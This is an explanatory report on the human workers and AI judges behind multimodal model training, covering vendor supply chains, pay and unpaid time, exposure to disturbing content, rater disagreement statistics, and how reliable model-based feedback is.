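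GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Hitachi, employs some of its workers directly and gets others from at least seven staffing firms, according to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity produced this study in 2025. The figure of seven comes from confidential union records, so outsiders can't check it. The study's link between GlobalLogic and Google also relies on statements from the union and from workers who say they rate Google's products. One of these workers, hired through the staffing firm Digitive, couldn't get a clear answer about what data the company was collecting on workers' performance, or why. Digitive may not have known, since it supplies workers but doesn't run the project.

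The vendor can also be wrong about who is doing the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a WhatsApp group whose organizer offered verified US, Canadian and Philippine accounts on Outlier, another Scale AI platform. A lab that pays for the opinions of Canadian raters could therefore get those of people who live elsewhere. How often this happens is unknown.

### The move to specialists

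Almost anyone can spot a sixth finger in a generated picture, but OpenAI needed medically trained testers to notice that GPT-4V confused left and right in scans. As models improved, labs wanted more feedback that required expertise.

凤凰网's article gives another reason for the change. Chatbots trained on general ratings had learned to sound clever without becoming reliable enough for much professional work. Programming was an exception because software can test whether code runs. Financial analyses and advertisements have no such test, so labs began paying professionals to describe in detail what makes them good.

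Mercor's founders started it in 2023 as a recruitment site that matched overseas engineers with technology companies. They switched to supplying professionals to produce training data after AI developers kept asking for them. By 2025, investors valued the company at 10 billion dollars. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both been customers, and credits thousands of workers at Scale AI, Surge AI and similar companies with making ChatGPT fluent. Turing, another vendor, supplies programmers and other specialists to AI developers.

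Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026) reported that by late 2026, platforms such as Mercor were recruiting professionals at 100 dollars an hour or more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found even higher offers for lawyers. But the typical contractor probably earns much less. Mercor pays its 30,000 contractors a total of more than 4 million dollars a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times. That averages about 133 dollars each, or 80 minutes of work at 100 dollars an hour, so many contractors either earn far less than the advertised rates or get only a short day's work.

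Rates also differ widely between platforms. *The AI Training Rate Card* from AITraining.jobs compares job advertisements open to US residents. On 4 December 2026, the median rate for work in law, medicine and finance was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. Some of the gap may come from differences in the jobs, since a category this broad could include both surgeons and bookkeepers.

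General work continues alongside the specialist jobs, sometimes at falling pay. In late 2025, Mercor abruptly ended Musen, a project for Meta that employed about 5,000 people at its peak. Mercor then invited the workers to join a very similar project with base pay of $16 an hour instead of $21, according to Futurism's *Short Changed*, which cites Business Insider.

Hiring specialists doesn't guarantee that a lab uses their knowledge. A biologist with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that, apart from one task, experts did the same work as everyone else. Their study also describes how Google changed its rules for rating Gemini in late 2024. Raters had previously skipped answers that needed expertise they lacked, but under the new rules they had to rate the parts they understood. With a medical scan, a rater could judge the grammar of the model's description, but that score would reveal little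 about whether the model read the scan correctly.

Meta has also assigned its own engineers to the work. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, June 2026) described open anger in the 6,500-person unit after Meta drafted some of its staff to label data. Meta's chief technology officer called the reorganization "atrocious". Engineers can catch mistakes that a general annotator would miss, but people who resent a task may not do it carefully.

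### Meta's stake in Scale AI

In June 2025, Meta paid about $15 billion for 49% of Scale AI, whose customers included Google and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). The stake carried no voting rights, but Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to work for Meta.

Other labs had good reason to worry, because a vendor can learn from a lab's orders where the lab's models fail and what it plans to build. If Google suddenly ordered thousands of corrected answers about X-rays, the vendor could guess that Google was planning a medical product.

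Google had planned to pay Scale AI about $200 million in 2025, according to a Reuters report cited in *Google may cut ties with Scale AI after Meta's $14.3B stake* (Çelebi, 2025). Google then decided to leave Scale AI, reportedly to keep its plans and data from Meta, according to *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (SOMO, 2026), which puts Google's share of Scale AI's revenue at around 20%.

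OpenAI's position seemed to change within days. On 16 June, *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI* (Nolan, 2025) quoted OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, as saying that the company would keep working with Scale AI. By 19 June, a spokesperson had confirmed that OpenAI was phasing out the work, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025). Meta's investment in Scale AI may have hastened OpenAI's departure, but OpenAI had already begun to reduce its use of Scale AI before the deal. Scale AI met only a small fraction of OpenAI's data needs.

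About a month after the deal, Scale AI cut 200 full-time employees and 500 subcontractors. It told SOMO that it remained independent and that there was "no evidence linking the Meta investment to contributor earnings or opportunities". The contributors are the freelancers on its platforms, so the job cuts don't directly contradict this. But a vendor that loses a fifth of its revenue would normally have fewer tasks to hand out. Figures on freelancers' hours before and after the deal would show whether they got less work.

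Scale AI has since moved towards business and government customers. In July 2026, it appointed Francis deSouza, a former Google Cloud executive, as chief executive (Dina, 2026, *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*). In December, it cut dozens of jobs in the team that works with AI labs, but said it was still investing in that business (Faisal, 2026, *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*). Faisal's article lists OpenAI and Google among the team's customers, which would mean that they hadn't left completely or had returned. It cites neither lab, so this remains unconfirmed.

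Switching vendors doesn't remove the risk of leaks between competitors. Mercor has worked for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and it plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and win Chinese AI developers as customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Meta used Mercor for Musen after buying nearly half of Scale AI.

The customers have most of the bargaining power in this market. SOMO, a Dutch research group, used public sources to map at least 30 vendors that serve Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Nvidia, but didn't study contract clauses. It found some vendors that depended on a single customer for 14% to 48% of their revenue, while the customers used several vendors and could move work between them.

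US raters working on Google projects for the Australian vendor Appen won a raise from 10 to 14.50 dollars an hour in 2023, after a campaign with union support. In 2024, Google ended its contract with Appen, which had brought in about 30% of the vendor's revenue, and Appen cut at least 100 employees. Google said that it wanted to be more efficient and would move the work to new suppliers. The timing doesn't prove that Google ended the contract because of the raise, but other vendors may well have concluded that it did.

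### Voices, cameras, screens and disturbing images

Multimodal work can require people to provide recordings of themselves. AWU-CWA and TechEquity found that data workers occasionally contribute their own data, but the two groups don't report separate pay rates for it. OpenAI and Meta don't report the pay or consent terms for the speakers and actors whose voices they used. The consent terms matter because a speaker who agrees to read a few sentences may not expect software to read thousands more in the same voice.

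Filming daily life also affects people who haven't agreed to be filmed. Someone who wears Meta's glasses is a customer, not a paid annotator, and may record a partner, a child or a stranger. In February 2026, the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reported that the glasses had captured intimate moments, and that it was unclear how Meta stored and used the recordings. Grace told Arends that Meta emptied the workers' task queues that night, and that a search began for whoever had spoken to the journalists.

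In April, after Meta gave notice that it was ending the work in Nairobi, Sama laid off more than 1,000 people. It offered them counselling, but Grace was wary of the counsellors because they spent their lunch breaks with senior managers. Neither Meta nor Sama answered Arends's request for comment.

The best-documented case of screen recording is Meta's programme for its own employees. They received their usual salaries, and they could opt out only after they protested. *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes accusations that the programme was a form of surveillance.

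Contractors may have to accept monitoring before they can start work. Mercor, for example, required a contractor named Katya to install monitoring software on her computer. Vendors use such software to check hours and catch cheating, but a recording of an expert at work looks much like the demonstrations labs pay people to make. Workers therefore need to know whether recordings of them will also be used as training data. Contractors who work on Google's help pages for Accenture gained some protection in 2024, when their union contract banned software that monitors keystrokes and mouse movements.

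Annotators may have to study violent images closely to teach a model about them. In *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a report by the news agency AFP published in Dawn, the Kenyan annotator Ephantus Kanyugi described outlining wounds in crime-scene photographs. Annotators had to zoom in on the bodies, and Kanyugi said nobody offered them psychological support.

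In the US, 70% of the workers surveyed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive material. Most could refuse or move to another project, but 11% said they would lose their job if they didn't sign. A Telus worker who had seen videos of people dying and cats being tortured said that opting out might leave them with no tasks. A GlobalLogic worker hired through the staffing firm Cynet described a mandatory form for material that included mutilation, suicide and child sexual abuse. Workers had to ask a supervisor before leaving such a task, and nobody talked it through with them afterwards.

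| Support from the employer | Share of workers |
|---|---|
| None | 62% |
| Online or telephone therapy | 22% |
| Paid "wellness time" | 11% |
| Time limit on sensitive work | 1% |
| Other services | 9% |

Workers could choose more than one answer. A time limit was the least common measure, although it is the only one listed that directly reduces how much disturbing material a person sees. Tahlia Kirk, an Accenture writer who works on Google projects, suggested moving people to other work at the same pay after six months to a year.

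Workers have sued Scale AI in the US, accusing it of exposing them to traumatic content without enough protection. Scale AI wouldn't discuss the cases with AFP but said it always warns workers about sensitive topics, lets them stop a task at any time, and provides mental health resources and an anonymous hotline. The right to stop protects workers only if they can use it without losing pay or future tasks.

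### Pay and unpaid time

The most detailed recent figures on US pay also come from AWU-CWA and TechEquity, who surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They recruited participants through social media and worker networks. They wrote in the introduction to their *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* that one goal was to support efforts "to build worker power", which may have attracted people unhappy with their jobs.

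The study's 160 respondents weren't a random sample, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Most respondents who named an employer worked for general vendors such as Telus and GlobalLogic. The list of employers includes Mercor but not Turing. Some details in the study are also inconsistent, such as the share of independent contractors, which is 23% in one passage and 19% in another. The study is better evidence that certain problems exist than of how common they are.

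Respondents earned a median of 15 dollars an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or 22,620 dollars a year. Pay is much lower in many other countries, as the table shows.

| Work | Place and date | Pay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Meta's AI systems for Sama | Kenya, 2026 | About $230 a month before tax | Arends |
| Small labelling tasks on five platforms | Colombia, 2025 | 5 to 25 cents per task | Dawn |
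| Rating for Telus | US, 2025 | $12 to $14 an hour | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| Specialist tasks advertised by Outlier | Country not given, 2025 | $30 to $50 an hour | Dawn |
| Legal work, advertised | Country not given, October 2026 | Up to $400 an hour | PYMNTS |

One hour at the top rate for lawyers would pay more than Grace earned in a month. Rents and prices are much lower in Nairobi than in New York, but she said her salary hadn't really been enough even there.

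Hourly rates also leave out unpaid time. Two-thirds of the US respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for waiting. More than half received nothing for the tests they took to qualify for work. Of the 31% who had experienced a suspension, nearly nine in ten went without pay during it.

Outlier workers describe similar problems in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*. One in Portugal estimated earning about 4 dollars an hour after counting unpaid training and meetings, and one in the US estimated less than 5 dollars. These are individual estimates, and others on the platform may earn much more.

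Time limits can affect the quality of the data as well as the pay. A Telus worker described having five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video lasted three hours. Anyone who took ten minutes was paid for only five. At 14 dollars an hour, the task would pay 1.17 dollars, so a worker who watched the whole three-hour video would earn 39 cents an hour. A sensible worker will skip through it, and the lab will receive a judgment from someone who hasn't watched the full video.

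Pay for red-teaming can be even less predictable. A former Outlier worker had two hours to make a model misbehave and would earn nothing if they failed. Under that arrangement, testers earn less when the model is safer, and they have a reason to repeat attacks they know will work instead of looking for new ones.

Many respondents nevertheless wanted to keep their jobs if the pay and conditions improved. They liked working from home and choosing their hours, especially if they were ill, disabled or caring for someone. A Cynet contractor with long COVID had given up a job on a campus after repeated infections, and a Telus worker in Pennsylvania fitted tasks around her daughter's naps. These workers might not be able to take a better-paid job in an office.

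### What could verify Google's wage claim

Google stated in its Gemini 1.0 report that its contracts require data vendors to pay workers at least a local living wage. A living wage is an estimate of what a person needs to cover basic costs in a particular place, and it's usually higher than the legal minimum. Scale AI makes a weaker promise. It told AFP that its hourly rates are at or above the minimum wage in the countries where it operates.

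Some workers' accounts are hard to reconcile with Google's statement. Kirn Gill II, who rates Google search results for Telus in Missouri, earned $14 an hour in 2025, 25 cents above the state's minimum wage. A Telus worker in Richmond, Virginia, earned the same and couldn't cover basic needs. This doesn't prove that Google or its vendors broke the rule, because Google made the statement about its work on Gemini, and it might not apply to people who rate search results.

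An earlier Google policy set a minimum wage of 15 dollars an hour for temporary, vendor and contract workers, but it didn't cover raters because their hours were capped below the level needed to qualify, according to OnLabor (2024). Many raters earned less than that minimum.

To verify the living-wage claim, an auditor would need to know which benchmark Google uses for each place and which contracts contain the requirement. The auditor would also need payroll records from the vendors and their subcontractors, since a vendor could pay its own staff properly while a staffing firm further down the chain paid less. The records would have to include all the time that people spend on the job:

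$$\text{real hourly wage} = \frac{\text{total pay}}{\text{paid hours} + \text{unpaid hours}}$$

At the US survey's medians, a worker earns $435 for 29 paid hours, or $15 an hour. If the worker also spends eight unpaid hours waiting for tasks, the effective wage is $11.76 an hour.

Payroll records won't show unpaid time that the vendor never logged, so the auditor would also have to interview workers without their managers present. Fairwork (2025), a research project based at Oxford, has assessed Sama against principles that include fair pay, conditions and contracts. Such an assessment can show how a vendor treats its workers in general, but to test Google's claim, an auditor would need to know which workers were on Google's projects.

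The auditor should choose the workers at random from a full list, so that neither the vendor nor a union can influence the result. The auditor could feasibly reach them, at least in the US. The Alphabet Workers Union's *Every Google Worker* describes how members used internal email in early 2022 to send a survey to nearly 26,000 of Google's US vendor staff. Google could give an independent auditor similar access, though the list would also have to include raters in other countries and those without a company email address.

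## Disagreement between raters and the use of models as raters

Better pay and realistic time limits would prevent some careless ratings, but careful raters disagree too. Suppose five people compare two generated videos of a street market and say which has higher quality. One mistakenly overlooks an arm that passes through a crate. Two others interpret the question differently from each other, because the instructions don't say whether "quality" means a sharp picture or natural movement. The last two notice everything and agree on what the question means, but one loves the saturated colours and the other finds them garish.

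When raters disagree, the lab can't tell why from their votes alone. It can retrain or outvote a rater who makes errors, and it can rewrite unclear instructions. But if the raters hold different views, these fixes don't help, and the lab has to decide whose view its model should follow.

### Measuring agreement

The share of items on which raters agree can be misleading, because they would agree on some of them by chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

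$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

- $D_o$ is the observed disagreement, the share of pairs of ratings of the same item that differ.
- $D_e$ is the disagreement to expect if someone shuffled all the ratings among the items at random.

Alpha is 1 when raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often.

Suppose two raters check 100 generated pictures for harmful content. Both flag the same 5 pictures, each flags 5 more that the other passes, and both pass the remaining 85. They agree on 90% of the pictures, so $D_o$ is 0.10. Their 200 ratings include 20 flags, so two ratings drawn at random would differ with probability

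$$D_e = \frac{2 \times 20 \times 180}{200 \times 199} = 0.181$$

and alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.181, or 0.45. This is much less impressive than 90%, because two raters who each flagged ten pictures at random would already agree on about 82 of the 100. If each had flagged half the pictures and they still agreed on 90, alpha would be 0.80.

For scores from 1 to 5, one version of Krippendorff's alpha counts a 1 and a 5 as a larger disagreement than a 4 and a 5, but no version shows why the raters disagreed.

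### What a majority vote hides

A majority vote works well against careless errors. If each rater independently gets a clear question wrong 10% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time and a majority of five 0.9%. When the instructions are unclear, the majority answer just reflects how most raters happened to read them.

Suppose 30% of people find a picture demeaning, for reasons they could explain. A majority vote of five people chosen at random will pass the picture 84% of the time, and a vote of 101 will almost always pass it. Adding raters makes the lab more confident in the label, but the label doesn't record the objections of the 30%. Storing the vote split along with the majority label would take almost no extra effort, including for votes by three or six raters like those Meta used for Movie Gen.

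### How much clearer instructions help

Few researchers who evaluate video generators check whether their raters agree. *Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 89 papers on video generation published since 2016, 44 of which used only automatic metrics. Of the other 45, only two measured agreement between raters, and none shared the code for its rating interface.

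The researchers proposed a standard protocol in which raters compare two videos on six questions. Four are meant to be objective and come with specific things to look for, such as flickering or movement that breaks physical laws. The other two, about ethics and personal preference, leave more to the rater's judgment. Before starting, raters read guidelines and worked examples for each question.

To test the training, the researchers compared trained and untrained people recruited by their own laboratory. The table shows alpha within each group of five.

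| Question | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| Video quality | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Consistency over time | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Motion | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Match with the prompt | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Ethics | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Personal preference | 0.20 | 0.28 |

Agreement rose on every question, so unclear instructions had caused part of the disagreement. The unclear instructions had also affected how recruits ranked the five video generators. Trained recruits produced the same ranking as experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, but untrained recruits produced a different one.

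Raters still had low agreement after training, and they agreed slightly less on how well the output matched the prompt, a supposedly objective question, than on personal preference. Training can also raise agreement by teaching all raters the same taste. This is harmless when they judge whether a face changes between frames, but raters who have studied examples of preferable videos may stop reporting their own preferences.

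In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark to test reward models on text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. They tried to make the question raters were answering clear by giving each item written criteria. Three doctoral students in computer science wrote the criteria, and then each independently judged which of two outputs better met a given criterion, or called a tie. The researchers discarded 23% of the items because the criteria were invalid, and then 15% because the preferences conflicted. This left 3,725 items, probably out of 5,700 to 6,000.

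Extra votes couldn't have fixed the items with invalid criteria, because the question was faulty. The 15% with conflicting preferences may have included errors, ambiguous criteria and real differences of opinion, and the researchers discarded them all. That makes sense for a benchmark, which needs right answers, but it means the benchmark can't measure how a reward model handles questions that divide even three computer science students, let alone people with less in common.

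### Who finds an image harmful

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, kept and studied the disagreements between raters. To build their dataset, DIVE, the team from Google DeepMind and Google Research showed 1,000 generated images and their prompts to 637 raters in the US and UK. They recruited similar numbers from 30 groups, each a combination of gender, age range and ethnicity. Each rater scored about 50 images for how harmful they found them and how harmful they thought other people would find them.

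Overall reliability was only 0.24, partly because the researchers favoured images that had divided an earlier set of raters. Some of the disagreement was between demographic groups. The probability that a woman gave a higher score than a man was 0.55, and that a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater was 0.57. Age made practically no difference, with a probability of 0.503 even for the two age groups that differed most. When raters were asked about harm to others, the probabilities for gender and ethnicity fell to 0.52 and 0.53, so people seem to have partly anticipated reactions they didn't share.

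Young Black raters agreed with one another 39% more than with everyone else, the largest such difference. If their agreement with others was near the overall 0.24, their agreement among themselves was only about 0.33. Most disagreement was therefore between people of the same age range and ethnicity. A lab that balances its raters by group will include more views, but it can't assume that one member of a group represents the rest.

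The researchers also simulated the small panels that labs often use. They repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, and averaged each set. Among 450 images chosen for possible bias, panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each tended to flag 24 to 28 that the other panel passed. A lab whose five raters included no one from one of these groups could therefore miss about 5% or 6% of these images.

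Two automatic safety classifiers and raters trained in safety policy also missed many images, especially biased ones, that the diverse raters found harmful. The policy raters may have lacked the relevant experience, or they may have correctly applied a narrower written policy. Rastogi and colleagues can't tell which, because they had no demographic information about the policy raters.

### Checking the raters

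Labs use several checks to find errors, and each costs time or money.

| Check | What it finds | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qualification test or practice round | People who lack the skill or misread the instructions | Hours of work before any usable data |
| Items with known answers | People who click without looking | Paid ratings that add no new data |
| Repeated items | People who contradict themselves | An extra rating for each repeat |
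| Audit | Mistakes in finished work | A second, often better-paid person's time |

*RoboJudge* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much practice raters can need. Twenty people were trained to score generated videos of robots and human hands handling objects, on a scale from 1 to 5. In the first practice round, two raters gave the same score 32.8% of the time. By the fourth, they did so 52.9% of the time and were within one point 92.1% of the time. Each round used 100 videos, so the four rounds took 8,000 ratings if everyone scored every video. Some employers don't pay for qualification tests, which leaves workers to bear such costs.

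Rastogi and colleagues gave each rater five plainly harmless images as items with known answers, such as a photo of an Irish dog for the prompt "Photo of an Irish dog". These made up 9% of the items, or about $2 of each rater's $22.50 fee. The researchers also reviewed anyone who had chosen "not harmful" more than 35 times. Such a rater might be careless or just hard to offend, so they looked at comments and timings before excluding anyone. An automatic cut-off could have removed an honest opinion.

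Showing raters the same item twice helps to distinguish guessing from a real difference of opinion. A rater who scores the same picture very differently an hour later is probably guessing. One who disagrees with everybody else but gives the same score both times more likely holds a different view, although raters may remember a striking picture and repeat their first score.

Wang, Stevens and colleagues (2024), in *Model-in-the-Loop (MILO)*, describe how Meta audits annotations. Experienced auditors grade finished work on several criteria, and software combines the grades into a score. Work that scores too low goes back to the annotator and stays out of the training data. In their example, an answer gets 3 out of 5 for helpfulness, 2 for truthfulness and 5 for harmlessness:

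$$0.3 \times \frac{3}{5} + 0.3 \times \frac{2}{5} + 0.4 \times \frac{5}{5} = 70\%$$

An average like this lets good grades make up for a serious mistake. Meta's criteria for answers about images included seven for helpfulness and only one, accuracy, for honesty. If all eight had equal weight, an answer with the lowest of three grades for accuracy and the highest for everything else would still score 92%. A separate minimum grade for accuracy would prevent this.

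### Models that draft for people

The mildest form of model assistance gives people a draft to accept or change. Wang, Stevens and colleagues at Meta tested this in two controlled experiments.

In the first, 46 annotators labelled comments on social media posts, for example as funny or disrespectful. For half of the annotators, a small Llama model had already selected likely labels. Over 1,187 comments, these annotators were 12% faster, saving about three seconds per comment, and accuracy was practically unchanged at 96.5%.

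The second experiment was closer to the work behind a multimodal model. Two groups of ten annotators answered the same questions about 714 images. One group could generate a draft with a version of Llama 3, but had to write its own answer next to it. Auditors then compared the two groups' answers without knowing which group had written each one. In the last two columns, a positive number means the answers written with a draft won more often.

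| Type of question | Images | Seconds without draft | Seconds with draft | Helpfulness, lead in points | Honesty, lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 494 | 389 | 444 | 0 | +4 |
| Creative writing | 45 | 484 | 335 | +28 | +5 |
| Reading text | 45 | 156 | 289 | +20 | +18 |
| Recognizing objects | 44 | 213 | 443 | +20 | −24 |
| Understanding a scene | 40 | 244 | 551 | −7 | −33 |
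| Suggestions | 46 | 268 | 490 | −11 | −7 |
| All | 714 | 354 | 436 | +3 | 0 |

Model-written drafts made the work 23% slower overall and the answers 39% longer, with little average gain in quality. They helped with creative writing and reading text. But annotators sometimes copied the model's hallucinations about a scene into their own answers, an example of anchoring, in which a suggestion pulls a person's judgment towards it.

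This doesn't necessarily contradict the benefits that Meta and ByteDance reported from drafts. The annotators in this experiment were new to the tool and had to read several paragraphs before writing their own answer, whereas correcting a draft may take only a few keystrokes. But correcting a draft also makes it easier to leave an error in place.

Ma and colleagues used models to draft scores. For a training set of about 12,000 videos, they averaged the scores of three commercial models and had people revise them, much as ByteDance's raters began from a model's ranking. They didn't use draft scores for their 800 test videos. One person scored each video, another reviewed the scores, and an expert decided the final scores.

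RoboJudge-9B, a small model trained on the revised scores, predicted the test scores better than any of the three models that had supplied the drafts. This suggests that people's revisions improved the drafts. But an average of three models can be more accurate than any one of them, so some of the gain may have come from combining the models.

### Models that choose what people see

Labs can also save money by using models to choose which comparisons people rate. Comparing every pair of generators takes 10 comparisons per prompt for five generators and 45 for ten. In Zhang, Ma and colleagues' protocol, raters begin with 200 pairs of videos that automatic metrics score about equally. Software then estimates each generator's strength, skips comparisons with a predictable winner, and stops once the ranking has been stable for several batches.

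Raters judged an average of 1,068 pairs instead of 2,000 and produced the same ranking, at about 53% of the cost. About three-quarters of the skipped comparisons involved Gen2, which was clearly the best generator. This method suits evaluation better than training, because clear wins are useful for a reward model. Meta, for example, kept only the stronger preferences from Llama 3's text comparisons.

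The researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers 5 cents per task, which apparently meant answering all six questions about one pair of videos. To earn the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, a worker would have had to finish a pair about every 25 seconds. At that rate of pay, replacing the workers with a model would save little money, and the workers have little time to watch both videos carefully.

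Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used people to steer machine labelling on a much larger scale, though only for text. They ran the following steps eight times:

1. People labelled a set of comparisons under a strict protocol.
2. The researchers trained a reward model on comparisons that language models had labelled, and tested it on the human-labelled ones.
3. For each test comparison, software retrieved similar unchecked ones. It took eight if the reward model had been wrong, four if it had given the right answer a probability of 60%, and one if it had given it 90%.
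4. Language models labelled the retrieved comparisons, with similar human-labelled examples in their prompts.

In a second stage, which involved no people, reward models and language models checked tens of millions more comparisons. The final training set included 26 million of the 40 million total comparisons.

In the first round, filtering by language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3 points. Putting human-labelled examples in the language models' prompts added 0.9 points, so a fairly small amount of human work improved many machine labels.

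These people also had help. In a separate test, raters who saw only the conversation and two answers raised the score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had notes on what the user probably wanted, and 3.2 when they had search engines and other AI models as well. The results may not carry over to images, since a search engine can't help a rater check the number of fingers in a generated picture.

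### Models that replace people

In *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025) used a model to make all the new judgments. They trained a reward model, UnifiedReward, on about 236,000 examples combined from existing datasets. It can compare two outputs or score one, and it works on generated images, generated videos, and answers about images or videos.

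To make training data, an image generator might produce eight pictures for a prompt. UnifiedReward compares them in four pairs, which gives four winners and four losers, and then scores all eight. The highest-scoring winner becomes the chosen picture and the lowest-scoring loser the rejected one. The scores make it unlikely that a good picture is rejected just because it was paired with a better one. The generator trains on the resulting pairs with DPO. Wang, Zang and colleagues report consistent improvements in generating and understanding images and videos.

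Models can also replace auditors. Wang, Stevens and colleagues had Llama 3 grade 397 human answers about images on four criteria. Researchers agreed with all four grades 79.55% of the time, but most answers received the top grade on every criterion, so chance could account for much of that agreement. The researchers also saw the model's grades before giving their own, which could have biased them toward agreeing. The test left out accuracy, the criterion for which an auditor most needs to look at the image.

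### The argument over AI feedback

The main argument for AI feedback is cost. Rastogi and colleagues spent about $14 per image on raters. Wang, Stevens and colleagues cite an estimate that ChatGPT was about twenty times cheaper than Mechanical Turk workers for labelling text. A model can also judge outputs as fast as another model produces them, and it doesn't get tired or start interpreting the instructions differently halfway through.

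But a rater can be consistent and still be wrong. Human errors partly cancel out when different people make different ones. If several models miss the same kind of error, such as an extra hand, their majority vote will be wrong too, and the model they train won't learn to avoid the mistake. Human raters who see the models' suggestions can anchor on them and repeat their errors. Ratings can also drift, because a model whose preferences differ slightly from people's will give higher ratings to outputs that match its own, and repeated training can widen the gap unless people check the results.

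*WorldReasonBench* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict people's judgments of video. Fifteen trained people rated videos for sound reasoning about what should happen next, consistency over time, and appearance, and the researchers turned these ratings into about 6,000 comparisons. Excluding ties, GPT-5.4 picked the same winner as people 71% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Flash 63%, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B 74%.

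When choosing between two videos, a judge model was right 89.1% of the time if people had given them very different scores, but only 47.5% of the time if the scores were close. Chance probably decided some of the close cases for the human raters too. Models therefore seem good enough to reject plainly bad videos, but they are much less useful for choosing between two good ones, which a lab will need to do more often as its generator improves.

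The judges also had trouble ranking the generators. People put Seedance 2.0 first, while the judge put two versions of Sora 2 first. The judge received only eight frames per video, so the frames from longer Sora clips covered more events, and the frames from Seedance clips didn't show how smoothly things moved. Wu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.80 between the two rankings, but their published ranks give 0.76. A judge that ranked all commercial generators above open ones, but ordered each group at random, would average 0.75.

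Asking narrower questions worked much better. One model answered five to seven questions about what happened in each video, and another checked its answers against the known answers. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.955 with people's ranking. Clearer questions seem to help models, as they helped Zhang, Ma and colleagues' raters, but someone has to write and check the questions.

There is also some evidence that models share blind spots. GPT, Gemini and Qwen models all found the same category hardest, videos in which text or data had to stay correct, so a panel of all three would offer limited protection there. Similarly, in Omni-Reward (2025), Jin and colleagues found that the models they tested did especially badly on generated sound, 3D objects and edited images. The best commercial model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, matched people's judgments 66.5% of the time across Omni-Reward's tasks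 when ties were allowed.

Ma and colleagues compared 29 model judges with human scores for their robot and hand videos. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest overall correlation of the general models, at 0.63. The best correlation was 0.73 for whether the video followed the instruction, but only 0.61 for whether it obeyed physics. GPT-5.5 missed duplicated stickers and extra hands, and another model gave credit for opening a refrigerator whose door stayed shut. Giving GPT-5.5 eight frames per second instead of two made no difference, so its errors did not come only from missing the relevant moments.

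Gemini's scores correlated highly with people's but matched them exactly only 29% of the time. It could be useful for choosing the best of several videos but unreliable for a rule such as "keep everything that scores 4 or more". Among the general models, GPT-5.2 had the highest rate of exact matches, at 42%. Trained human raters matched one another 53% of the time in their last practice round, so part of the models' mismatch with people comes from disagreement among people.

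Training on human-revised scores raised RoboJudge-9B's correlation to 0.72, from 0.40 for the model it started from, and the trained model matched people's exact scores 47% of the time. It also improved on two other video benchmarks, but on one of them its correlation with human judgments of physics was still only 0.35. A lab that wants to use such a judge on a new kind of video would need fresh human scores to find out whether it works.

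A judge that predicts the average score well may still not reproduce the range of people's views. Rastogi and colleagues asked a small Gemma model to rate their images as a member of each demographic group would. Its scores had a correlation of 0.23 with that group's ratings, compared with 0.02 when the prompt named no group, and adding example ratings didn't help. A larger model might do better, but a lab would learn very little from this one's ratings about what each group finds harmful.

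## What the four labs disclose

Labs use both people and models as raters, but according to Lambert, the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Outsiders have to rely on what the labs publish, mostly in system cards and technical reports.

OpenAI used to publish far more. It described its human feedback in detail in the 2022 InstructGPT paper and also released the contractors' instructions, which Lambert still cites as a popular example. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the training method and how it built the dataset, citing competition and safety. So it had stopped describing its human feedback in detail before it released GPT-4V.

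### Seven details about the people and their work

The table shows what the labs have published about the human feedback they use in training. It covers the number of raters and labels, the instructions, how the lab selected the raters, their pay, vendor names, and the use of user data. "Partly" means that the lab gives some of the answer. Figures about red-teamers, or about raters who only evaluated finished models, don't count.

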